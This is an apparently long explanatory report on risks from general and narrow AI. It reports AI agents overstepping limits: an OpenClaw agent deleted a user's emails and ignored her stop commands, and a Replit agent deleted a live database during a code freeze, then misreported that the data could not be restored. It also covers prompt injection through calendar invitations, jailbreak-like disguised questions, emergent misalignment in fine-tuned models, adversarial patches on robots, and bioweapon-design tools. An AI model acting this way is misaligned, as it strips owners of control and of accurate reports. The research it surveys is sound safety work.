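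In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair tested prompt injection on Google's Gemini assistants by hiding instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. Gemini read the hidden text when the victim simply asked about something ordinary, such as the week's appointments. The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks, whose effects included sending spam, extracting private data, streaming video of the user and operating devices in the home.

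The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical risk. This figure reflects their own assessment of how likely and how serious each threat was, not the share of attempts that succeeded. They had told Google about the problem early in 2025, and Google responded with measures that included more requests for confirmation and better detection of hidden instructions. With these measures in place, the researchers lowered their ratings to between very low and medium. Google said it knew of no real attacks that used these methods.

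Other measurements vary a lot. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which attacks on agents built on GPT-4 succeeded 24% to 47% of the time. They also ran twelve newer models on four safety benchmarks and found little agreement between the rankings. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.10. Some disagreement is to be expected because the benchmarks covered different risks and only some tested prompt injection. Even so, the disagreement means that a good score on one benchmark is little reason to trust an assistant with a mailbox.

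### A deleted inbox and a deleted database

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. Nobody had attacked the agent. Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to wait for her approval before acting. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox filled the model's context, so the software replaced the earlier text with a summary, a process known as compaction. According to her account in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the summary left out her instruction to wait.

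Yue told the agent several times from her phone to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer to shut down its processes. Compaction explains why her first instruction disappeared, but not why the agent ignored these new ones. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* reports that the agent afterwards added a rule to its permanent memory requiring approval before any bulk action. This is better than leaving the rule in a conversation, but the agent must still obey it.

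Yue had a clear way to regain control and used it, so this was not a loss of control in the sense used here. But the incident resembles the way flexible systems fail outside the conditions they were tested in. The test inbox never filled the context, so weeks of good behaviour there gave no evidence about what would happen when the context filled up.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit did more serious damage. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using it to build an application and had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than a thousand executives and companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as one of several in which real agents overstepped explicit limits.

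The agent may not have lost the instruction. Its apology acknowledged the freeze, although a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company said it would separate live databases from development databases and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. These remedies are more dependable than a stronger instruction, because an agent that cannot reach the live database cannot delete it, whatever its context contains.

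### An experiment on lost instructions

Ying and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent tested how much a lost instruction matters. They gave language-model agents routine jobs in a simulation and attached a prohibition to each job. In the mailbox job, for example, the agent had to present a list of messages and wait for confirmation before changing any of them. The agent could always finish the job, or ask for help, without breaking the rule.

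The researchers varied whether the agent was under pressure, such as a deadline, and whether the simulation gave it a tool it could use to break the rule. In half of the runs, the software also replaced the conversation partway through with a summary that kept the objective and the progress but left out the prohibition. Five models each did six jobs five times under each of the eight combinations of these conditions, for a total of 1,200 runs.

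| Prohibition still in the context? | Forbidden action available? | Runs with an unauthorised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9.3% |
| No | No | 0% |
| No | Yes | 55% |

Both zeros follow from the design, since an agent cannot take a forbidden action that is unavailable. When the action was available, leaving out the prohibition raised the rate from 9.3% to 55%. Pressure had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49% to 61% when the prohibition was missing and the action was available, though one of the five models broke the rule slightly less often under pressure.

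The results were lower on everyday assistant tasks, but in the calendar job, agents still moved or cancelled a meeting without permission in 23 of the 100 runs in which they could. In the mailbox job, the count was 31 of 100.

The researchers then tested the agents on ten new jobs under the worst conditions, and the agents broke the rule in 62% of 250 runs. When the researchers repeated these runs with the prohibition left in place and everything else unchanged, no agent broke the rule. Summarising did not by itself lead agents to break the rule, since on four of the jobs they broke it in 87% of runs when the summary omitted the prohibition and in none when the summary kept it.

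In one job, an agent had to prepare a plan for reversing a faulty software release and then wait for the person in charge. When a summary mentioned only the goal and an available fix, the agent changed the live system itself. The same model stopped and asked when the summary also included the prohibition on doing so.

Ying and colleagues call each of these violations a "loss of control", a term they apply to any unauthorised change that takes effect, even a cancelled meeting that the owner can restore a minute later. They wrote the faulty summaries on purpose, so 55% is not an estimate of how often real assistants overstep. It is debatable whether the agents did anything wrong, since a new employee given the same summary might also have reversed the release. On the ten new jobs, the most cautious model acted without permission in 30% of runs and the least cautious in 92%.

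Even agents that could still see the prohibition broke it in 28 of 300 runs of the original six jobs. Developers should preserve prohibitions whenever they compress a conversation, as the researchers recommend, but a model can still disregard an instruction in its context. Software outside the model can enforce permissions. If Yue's agent had been able to read her mail but not delete it, the faulty summary would have led to nothing more than some unwanted suggestions.

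### Separating breadth, tool access and autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that risks to people grow as users cede more control to an agent. It ranks systems on five levels, from models whose output has no effect on what the program does next to models that write and run new code. The top level combines the ability to run new code with the freedom to do so without approval, but an agent that can run new code may still have to wait for approval before every command.

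Autonomy without much access is usually harmless. An early Alexa set timers and played songs without anyone's approval, and the worst outcome was playing the wrong song. Autonomy mattered in Yue's case because the agent could also delete emails. As far as her account shows, she used the same agent for the same kind of task in both inboxes. It waited for her approval in the small inbox, so a bad suggestion wasted only a few seconds, but in the large one it acted without approval and its mistakes took effect before she could reach the computer.

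An assistant's access determines how much damage a mistake can do, and more skilled assistants don't always have more access. If Viticci is right, Siri AI has a weaker language model than most assistants, but someone who took it over could see more of its owner's life than they could by taking over a better chatbot with no connection to the phone. An assistant that can read private documents, read emails from strangers, and send messages gives an attacker everything needed to steal the documents.

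Breadth mainly affects what can trigger a failure, which is why a calendar invitation or a web page can redirect a language model. A chatbot without tools has the same weakness, but it can only mislead the person who reads its answer. The 2021 penny suggestion was this kind of failure. Web search had made a narrow assistant slightly broader without giving it any more access.

Owners give an assistant more access because it can handle more kinds of task, and then stop approving each step because there are too many steps. Frequent confirmation requests also become less useful once owners start agreeing to them without reading them.

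### Whether the assistant is still narrow

The modern assistant is arguably a riskier version of the old one. Both manage calendars, messages and household devices, and both sometimes contact the wrong person. Early assistants could also do many different tasks. By 2019, Alexa had more than 100,000 "skills", mostly small applications from outside developers.

But programmers had to write each skill separately, and Alexa could combine two only if someone had written code to do so. Language-model assistants work out combinations themselves, including some nobody trained them to perform, which makes them general-purpose AI by the definition used here. The new failures also depend on the new design. A stranger could not use a calendar entry to instruct an early assistant, because it never treated calendar text as a request. Compaction could not erase an early assistant's limits, which were in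 its code rather than in a conversation.

Virtual assistants have become more flexible in understanding requests than in acting on them. Amazon groups Alexa+'s abilities into "experts", each handling one type of task, and Siri AI can act only in apps whose developers have added support for it. Both understand almost any request but still choose from a list of permitted actions, though Amazon is also giving Alexa+ the ability to navigate the web. OpenClaw has no such list when its owner gives it full use of a computer.

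The history of assistants therefore gives little support to the idea that a narrow system gradually develops general-purpose risks as it improves. Alexa's speech recognition got better for years without making it vulnerable to instructions hidden in a calendar. Alexa became vulnerable to them when a language model replaced the old classifier, and it also took on any other weaknesses the model had.

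To owners, however, the replacement can look like an ordinary update. According to TechRadar, Alexa+ works on 97% of the hundreds of millions of devices that run Alexa, and Engadget reports that Prime subscribers can switch by asking the device to upgrade. Someone who connected a front-door lock to the old Alexa chose to trust a system that matched spoken commands to a list, but after the upgrade a language model may have access to the same lock.

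## Specialised products built on general-purpose models

Developers now typically build specialised models by narrowing a general-purpose one, as Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI*. For example, a company that supplies a booking assistant to a clinic rarely trains a model from scratch. Patients see an appointment tool, but the underlying model also contains knowledge of chemistry, tax law and the plots of many novels.

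Convenience explains much of this, but broad training can also make a narrow skill easier to learn. Michaud and colleagues gave small neural networks strings of ones and zeros and asked whether the number of ones in 16 particular positions was odd or even. When they trained 40 networks on that question alone, none learned it within two billion examples. When they added four easier questions, each about a different four of the 16 positions, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one. A network that can answer the easier questions only has to combine those four answers to solve the hard one. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

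Developers can narrow a general model by giving it instructions, fine-tuning it, removing some of its knowledge, or training a smaller model on its outputs. These methods differ greatly in how much of the original model they keep.

### Narrowing by instructions

The cheapest way to specialise a general-purpose model is with a system prompt, a block of text setting out the model's job and what it should refuse. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the model keeps all its original abilities. A tester can check how well the model follows these instructions by asking for something off-topic.

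The video game *AI Dungeon* used GPT-3, an early general-purpose language model, to run fantasy adventures. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) describes how players found prompts that turned the game to other purposes and gave them access to all of GPT-3's capabilities. They could do this because the game let them type in any text they liked. The paper contrasts the game with a facial recognition system, which does nothing useful without an image and can recognise only what its training covered.

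In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how often such instructions fail. They wrote system prompts for 21 single-purpose agents, listing what each agent should do, what it must refuse and how to resist manipulation. They asked each agent ordinary questions within its job, exam questions on unrelated subjects, and the same exam questions reworded to look like part of the job. On average, the models failed to refuse 12% of the plain off-topic questions and 71% of the disguised ones. The English results for four of the models show how much the models differed.

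| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Lei and colleagues combine these figures into one score, the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the average of the two refusal rates. Qwen-3 has an acceptance rate of 99.1% and an average refusal rate of 64%, which gives it a score of about 78. Mistral gets the highest score, 80, although it refuses more than a quarter of legitimate questions. A clinic would probably still prefer Qwen-3, even though a determined patient could get it to help with unrelated tasks such as algebra.

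Reminding Llama-3.3 of its policy in the prompt raised its refusals by 41%. The experiment shows that the original abilities remain accessible, but it does not show that using them causes harm, because the exam questions were harmless. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow a system prompt more closely.

### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning changes how a model behaves, but it often makes only a small change to the weights. Many developers freeze the original weights and train a small add-on called a low-rank adapter. The original weights still hold everything the model learned in pre-training, and removing the adapter restores the original model. Testers ask the model unrelated questions before and after fine-tuning to see how its behaviour has changed outside the intended task.

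In a 2025 study, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a response that contained a security vulnerability. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also unexpectedly began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) report in *An Emergent Mirage* that control models with matched training did not show it.

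In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI repeated the experiment and extended it from code to eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 questions in each field and produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for every question. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, asked the copies 44 unrelated questions, and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical.

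Training on any of the sets of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while training on the correct sets did not. One copy had learned only bad advice about car maintenance. When a user asked it for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to catch by skimming the training data.

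Wang and colleagues also varied the model and the training method. A version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so safety training doesn't seem to be the source of the problem. They then trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. It also became misaligned, and this time the version without safety training was clearly worse. Example answers can carry a tone of voice that a model might copy, but a reward is only a number, so the malice must have come from something already in the model.

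The amount of bad data needed to cause misalignment depends on the subject. In mixtures of good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with code, 75% of the examples had to be insecure. Wang and colleagues warn that these figures are not lower bounds, since other researchers have altered models' behaviour with much smaller fractions. Most of the datasets that cause misalignment are synthetic. When Wang and colleagues used human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were already slightly misaligned.

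Rao and colleagues are more sceptical about how robust the phenomenon is. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model became misaligned, recovered after only 40 safe examples and then seemed to resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model no longer resisted the second round. The experiment confirms that training on risky advice can cause misalignment, but it casts doubt on how easily that misalignment can be reversed.

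### Why the fault spreads

In pre-training, a language model learns to continue all kinds of text, including the speech of villains and swindlers. Wang and colleagues think that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens whatever in the model resembles a character who would give them, because this reduces the training error. The model would then show that character's other habits too.

To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into features, here about 2.1 million. They looked for features that had become more active after the bad fine-tuning. The one with the strongest influence on misalignment responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. When they artificially increased its activity in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers, and when they reduced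 it in the misaligned copies, the misalignment subsided. This is better evidence than a correlation because they changed the feature directly and the behaviour changed as a result.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and searched a million web documents for text that activates them. They found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. Perhaps a model takes on a villain's character only when the training data presents the villain's words as the assistant's answers.

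The state of the model before fine-tuning also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to partly predict how misaligned its answers to them would be afterwards. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona account does not predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether the character explains everything the model does.

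If this account is roughly right, a system trained from scratch on one task cannot develop the same fault. A traffic-control system trained on thousands of examples of dangerous merging will merge traffic dangerously, but it has never learned from stories about villains, so it has no character for the bad examples to strengthen. It also has no second task in which a character could show itself, since it cannot answer questions such as how to earn money quickly. This argument is based on how such systems are made, not on an experiment.

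A fault can still spread within a single task. KataGo learned only Go, and its failure to recognise ring-shaped groups of stones extended to rings of many sizes. A developer who finds such a fault at least knows where to look for more of it, but the supplier of a car-maintenance assistant has no particular reason to test what it says about bank robbery.

### Repairing a misaligned model

The simplest remedy is more fine-tuning on good examples. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o copy that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which cut misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, cut them to 0.5%. Some of the other bad behaviours they measured did not fully return to normal, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Rao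 and colleagues' result about answer length is a reason to check such recoveries with examples of equal length.

Developers can also intervene during fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Drake and Eberstadt found a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a misaligned persona and deleted it at every step of training. When they trained a low-rank adapter, the deletion reduced broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model still learned the coding skill. Deleting a random direction instead left the rate at 4.4%. When they adjusted all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model, deleting the persona direction reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, leaving nearly half of it.

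In a slightly different intervention, Drake and Eberstadt pushed a smaller model away from the persona direction while it trained on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%. They ran each condition only once, so chance may have contributed. Still, a developer who used this method, assuming it would work at least as well as deleting the direction, would have released a worse model.

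Monitoring a model's internal activity may be more dependable than either remedy. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures of good and bad training data, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, even though the 44 questions still detected no misalignment. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems. That model showed no misalignment on the same questions but had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. A supplier without access to the model's internal activity cannot make this check.

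### Removing knowledge and distilling smaller models

Unlearning means changing a model so that it loses particular abilities. One method is pruning, which deletes the parts of a network that contribute least to the desired task. Michaud and colleagues tried this on small networks that had learned two separate families of odd-or-even questions. They measured how much removing each neuron changed the error on the family they wanted to keep, then deleted the neurons that had the smallest effect.

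Michaud and colleagues then trained the pruned network a little more, but too briefly for it to learn the unwanted skill from scratch. If a skill comes back after so little training, much of it must have survived the pruning. This is a much stricter test than asking the pruned network questions, because a network can fail a question while keeping most of what it needs to answer it. In many of the networks, the unwanted skill partly returned. The two skills shared neurons, so the researchers could not remove one completely without damaging the other.

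A second technique worked better. Before pruning, they continued training on the wanted family while adding a penalty to the error,

R(θ) = Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θ_i²).

Here θ stands for the weights, and each group g contains all the weights attached to one neuron. A neuron with weights 3 and 4 adds 5 to the penalty. The penalty favours networks in which entire neurons have shrunk to zero, so the wanted skill moves into fewer neurons and the rest become safe to delete. In the network examined this way, no amount of pruning brought the unwanted skill back.

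Individual skills are harder to separate out in language models. Michaud and colleagues pruned a Llama model with about a billion parameters down to a smaller one that predicts Python code. After some retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, which suggests that the model has no distinct set of Python neurons. They list as a limitation that they did not test what else the pruned model could still do.

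Distillation produces a narrow model without having to delete anything from a general one. A small network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher, on examples from the narrow task. If the student starts with random weights, it can only pick up what those outputs convey. But distillation is less efficient than pruning. Michaud and colleagues needed fewer examples to build a small network that recognises even digits when they pruned a general digit recogniser than when they distilled it. Pruning also outperformed distillation for Python. A developer with limited resources therefore has some reason to choose pruning, even though it leaves more of the general model's other abilities in place.

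A student model can pick up traits from its teacher that aren't apparent in the teacher's outputs. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made a teacher misaligned by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the insecure code. The teacher then wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences, which would have looked harmless to a reader, could still make a student misaligned.

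A student model that had only ever seen numbers could not give a malicious answer in English, so this one must have learned English in earlier training. The result is therefore more relevant to the common practice of distilling into an existing general model than to training students from random weights. To test a distilled model properly, developers have to question it on subjects absent from the distillation data and compare it with a student of an unaffected teacher.

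### Robots that inherit faults

The model controlling a robot arm that sorts objects on a table may have begun as a chatbot that can look at pictures, even though the arm looks like a traditional narrow machine. Developers make a vision-language-action model by fine-tuning a vision-language model, which learned from images and text, to output movements. The new model can follow a spoken request to pick up the red cup because the original model had already learned what red cups look like.

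Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, tested whether robot models inherit weaknesses from the general-purpose model they were built on. They designed small digital patterns to confuse a publicly available vision-language model, without access to the robot models that other developers had made from it. They then pasted the patterns into the camera images of simulated robots and into still images of real scenes, covering 5% of each image. The robots' success rates fell substantially, including in tasks and settings the researchers had not used to design the patterns.

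Part of any drop in success caused by these patterns comes from blocking the robot's view. In simulation, a plain grey patch the same size as the patterns reduced the average success of one robot model, OpenVLA, from 69% to 48%. Pang and colleagues' patterns did the most harm when they were designed using the model that the robot model was actually built on, which is better evidence that the weakness was inherited. The patterns also did the most harm in tasks where the robot had to locate something precisely.

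Robot models did not always inherit the ancestor's weaknesses. The effect nearly vanished in models whose fine-tuning had substantially changed how the ancestor represented scenes, and in those that refine each movement over several steps, which smooths out the disturbance. Light fine-tuning is cheaper and preserves more of the ancestor's useful knowledge, but also more of its weaknesses. Two unrelated manufacturers could sell robots that fail on the same pattern because both started from the same free model.

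Specialisation also gives robots a defence that chatbots lack. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) finds that attacks which carry over between robot tasks often work by imitating the robot's appearance, so that the model misjudges where its arm is. The proposed defence uses the robot's joint sensors to calculate where the arm should appear in the camera image, then compares this with where the model perceives it.

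Defenders have little time for such checks. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) lists the need to respond in real time among the difficulties, along with irreversible physical damage and small errors that build up over a long task. These experiments concern faults of perception. Measuring how often a robot drops a cup does not show whether its model also inherits the characters behind emergent misalignment.

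### Restricted tools, filtered inputs and small models

Suppliers of specialised products can reasonably reply that their products should be judged by what the whole system can do, with its limited tools and filters, rather than by what the bare model can do. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues are among the more worried researchers, but their paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists several ways to make an AI agent less dangerous. Developers can narrow its knowledge to one field, limit its actions, shorten the period over which it can plan, and have a separate trustworthy system check what it proposes to do.

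Limiting what a system can do is the best supported measure, because it works whatever the model's weights contain. It worked in Tencent's experiment with lost instructions. A booking assistant that can only read and change appointments cannot empty a bank account, even if it has turned malicious. It can still tell a patient to stop taking a medicine, because giving advice requires no tools.

Input filters address the other half of the problem, but less reliably. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) proposes a gate that examines a language model's internal activity and rejects requests outside the product's field. Developers can build it from on-topic examples alone, which is useful because nobody can list every off-topic request. According to the paper, the gate may wrongly reject some groups of users more than others and may let some out-of-scope requests through,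 and the paper recommends using it as one safeguard among several. Lei and colleagues' disguised questions are the obvious test for any such filter. An input filter also cannot stop a model from giving malicious answers to ordinary questions.

Restricting a model's output can do more. If a supplier uses a language model to sort incoming letters and the surrounding software accepts only one of five labels, the model cannot give advice, and a user cannot turn it into a general chatbot as players did with *AI Dungeon*. A misaligned model could still mislabel letters, and a sender could still word a letter to get the label they want. An ordinary letter-sorting program can fail in the same ways, and the supplier can measure these failures by testing the model on letters with known labels. However, this restriction would not work for many products, because customers buy them for the conversation.

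The argument that small models are safer is plausible but has the least evidence behind it. Michaud and colleagues suggest that narrow models may have fewer dangerous capabilities and be easier to understand and verify. They also suggest that such models would lack the wide range of skills needed to act independently in the world. But their experiments measured only how well small models did the narrow task. A developer could check for other abilities by questioning a pruned or distilled model on other subjects, then retraining it briefly on one of them to see how quickly the ability returns.

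---

*This note is for the editor and is not part of the section.* I did not use S13, the journal version of Betley et al. According to the researcher's note, the tool blocked the preprint, with an instruction not to look for it at another address. Nothing I was given settles whether that also covers the journal article, which restates the same results. The section therefore relies on other papers' accounts of the original experiment, and lacks the experiment's own misalignment rates, the details of its comparison models and its comparison between models. If you clear S13, that material belongs under "Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment".

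## Severe harm from systems that remain narrow

A model that knows nothing outside its field can still do great harm if the field is dangerous enough. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an expert who wants to develop a new biological weapon needs only a model with strong biological abilities. On this view, the first society-wide harms may come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre in all others.

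Harm can also grow when no single system is especially skilled. Companies run many simple programs that trade shares or set prices, and these programs react to one another faster than people can follow.

### The 2022 toxicity test

The American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had software that proposed new drug molecules and used predictions of toxicity to avoid harmful ones. Before a conference on the misuse of new technologies, organised by the Swiss government's Spiez Laboratory, the company's researchers tried making the software look for toxic molecules instead. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes the result as a thought experiment that had become a "computational proof".

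The software proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours on an ordinary computer, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, as well as many new molecules predicted to be highly toxic. Urbina told the magazine that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before". People had changed only what they asked the software to look for. It had not malfunctioned or gained any skill, breadth, flexibility or autonomy.

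The researchers didn't make any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that their work showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design model, but didn't show that these particular molecules are toxic. Predicted toxicity is only a proxy for real toxicity and has the same weakness that Gao and colleagues measured in reward models, so some of the molecules predicted to be most toxic may be harmless or impossible to make.

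In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the idea of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already has enough of them. This is a good argument about small groups, since a group that cannot produce an agent chemists described decades ago gains little from a list of new ones. It is a weaker argument about states with their own chemists and laboratories.

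### Rating biological design tools

Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein or gene sequences. They predict the behavior of biological molecules or propose new ones, and researchers mostly use them to develop medicines and vaccines. Most do only one kind of task, though some of the largest arguably count as general-purpose models.

In 2025, RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index of the risks from these tools. They found more than 1,100 tools from 76 countries and chose 57 of the most advanced to assess in detail. Developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

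The assessors scored each of the 57 tools on how much its abilities could help someone cause harm, and on how mature and available it was. They then combined the scores (Zakaria 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 tools as "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 as "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 required no immediate action.

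Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source, so anyone could download and modify them. However, the index counts availability towards a tool's rating, which made open tools more likely to be rated Red. The assessors found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant abilities and how accessible it was, so developers apparently weren't restricting the more worrying tools more than the rest. A separate survey, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 biological tools.

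A Red rating means a tool could contribute to harm and people can get hold of it. It does not estimate how likely an attack is, whether an attacker could make what the tool designed, or how many people would suffer. RAND acknowledges that such assessments are mostly static, and it is building an observatory to rate new tools as they appear.

These ratings can go out of date quickly. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, judged that existing tools could design toxins but that the threat from these would probably be local. It said tools might predict some features related to the severity of a disease, but that there was too little data for them to do this well. It also concluded that no tool could design a virus from scratch. Researchers have since used a biological AI model to generate a substantially modified virus, although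 it infects bacteria, not people.

### From a design to a weapon

A digital design for a toxin or virus cannot hurt anyone until somebody produces it. Attackers would have to get equipment and regulated materials and carry out complex laboratory procedures. They would also have to test what they made, because AI-generated designs often don't work as intended. The National Academies committee considered physical production a significant bottleneck that AI tools do not necessarily remove.

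Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences. The committee called this an important checkpoint, but warned that some AI-designed toxins might get past it and recommended research into better screening methods.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that analysts should study the whole chain from idea to weapon instead of testing only what a model knows about biology. As an invented example, suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of finding a workable design and a 1% chance of completing the later steps. The overall chance of success is 0.5%. A perfect design tool would raise it only to 1%, while an advance that made the later steps ten times more likely to succeed would raise it to 5%. Skill at design can therefore improve a lot while the risk of an attack changes much less. The paper concluded that the available evidence did not support popular fears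 about AI and biological weapons.

That was in December 2024, and some experts are more worried. The security organisation NTI ran an exercise about a fictional pandemic caused by attackers using AI. Its participants found the scenario plausible and thought that advances in AI were lowering the barriers to biological weapons. Such an exercise collects expert opinion and cannot measure how far the barriers have fallen. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a RAND study from August 2026 called the risk "potentially catastrophic yet manageable" and proposed nine ways to reduce it, including protecting the tools and their datasets. Automated laboratories are a particular concern because they could make production and testing easier, and the difficulty of those steps provides most of the remaining protection.

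### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The trading programs behind the flash crash were far simpler than a model that designs proteins, and several of them mattered only because of how they reacted to the others. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of two American market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, reconstructs the event. Share indices already down more than 4% that day fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered most of that second fall almost as quickly.

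At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The fund used a program that set its rate of selling at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If traders had exchanged 10,000 contracts in the last minute, the program's target for the next was about 900, and if they had exchanged 40,000, the target was 3,600.

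This rule is reasonable as long as high volume means that many people want to buy. That afternoon, volume rose because high-frequency trading firms, whose programs can buy and resell within a fraction of a second, bought some of the contracts and then passed them back and forth among themselves. The regulators called this "hot potato" trading. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes their figures for the worst few seconds, from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, when the firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. The rising volume led the fund's program to sell faster, although there were hardly any new buyers.

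The price of the E-mini fell another 1.7% in those seconds. Orders to buy had shrunk to $58 million, less than 1% of the $6 billion at the start of the day. The fall also spread to other markets, because traders who profit from price differences bought the falling contracts and sold the corresponding shares. Many firms had set their programs to stop trading when price movements became too unusual. Stopping protected each firm but removed still more buyers, and a few shares briefly sold for a penny.

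An automatic safeguard at the exchange then halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Buyers returned, and by about 3 p.m. most prices were close to where they had been before the crash.

Chilton (2010), then a member of the commission that regulates futures trading, concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". He also blamed bad economic news from Europe and a shortage of buyers. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the market on several days, including the day of the crash, by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. Economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed. Even if they contributed a great deal, most of the programs that turned the decline into a crash belonged to firms that did not want one.

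Engineers might have found nothing wrong if they had tested the selling program by itself, because it sold the planned share of the volume, as its owner had asked. To find the problem, they would have had to test it together with the programs that were creating the volume, which belonged to other companies.

### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

Unlike the flash crash, which was obvious and over in minutes, programs that set prices could do harm for years without anyone noticing. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such programs can learn to keep prices high without being told to.

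They simulated two firms that sold similar products. In every round, each firm's program chose one of 15 prices after seeing what both firms had charged in the round before. There are 15 × 15 = 225 combinations of earlier prices, so each program kept a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 numbers. Each number estimated the long-term profit from charging a particular price in a particular situation. After every round, the program updated one of them:

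new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation).

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives future profit. In the main experiments, δ was 0.95. The programs often tried random prices at first and did so less often as they learned. They could not communicate, and their designers had given them no information about how the market worked.

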